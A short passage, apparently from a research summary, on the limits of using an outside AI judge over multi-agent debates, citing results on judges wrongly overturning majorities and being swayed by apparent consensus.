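An outside judge can also make mistakes. Shu cites an experiment in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) in which a model read whole debates and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its changes were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. *The Formalism Trap* (2026) reports that the mere appearance of consensus can sway models evaluating debates. Showing the judge the reviewers' original verdicts and evidence, without their final agreement, might reduce this risk, but this is also untested.
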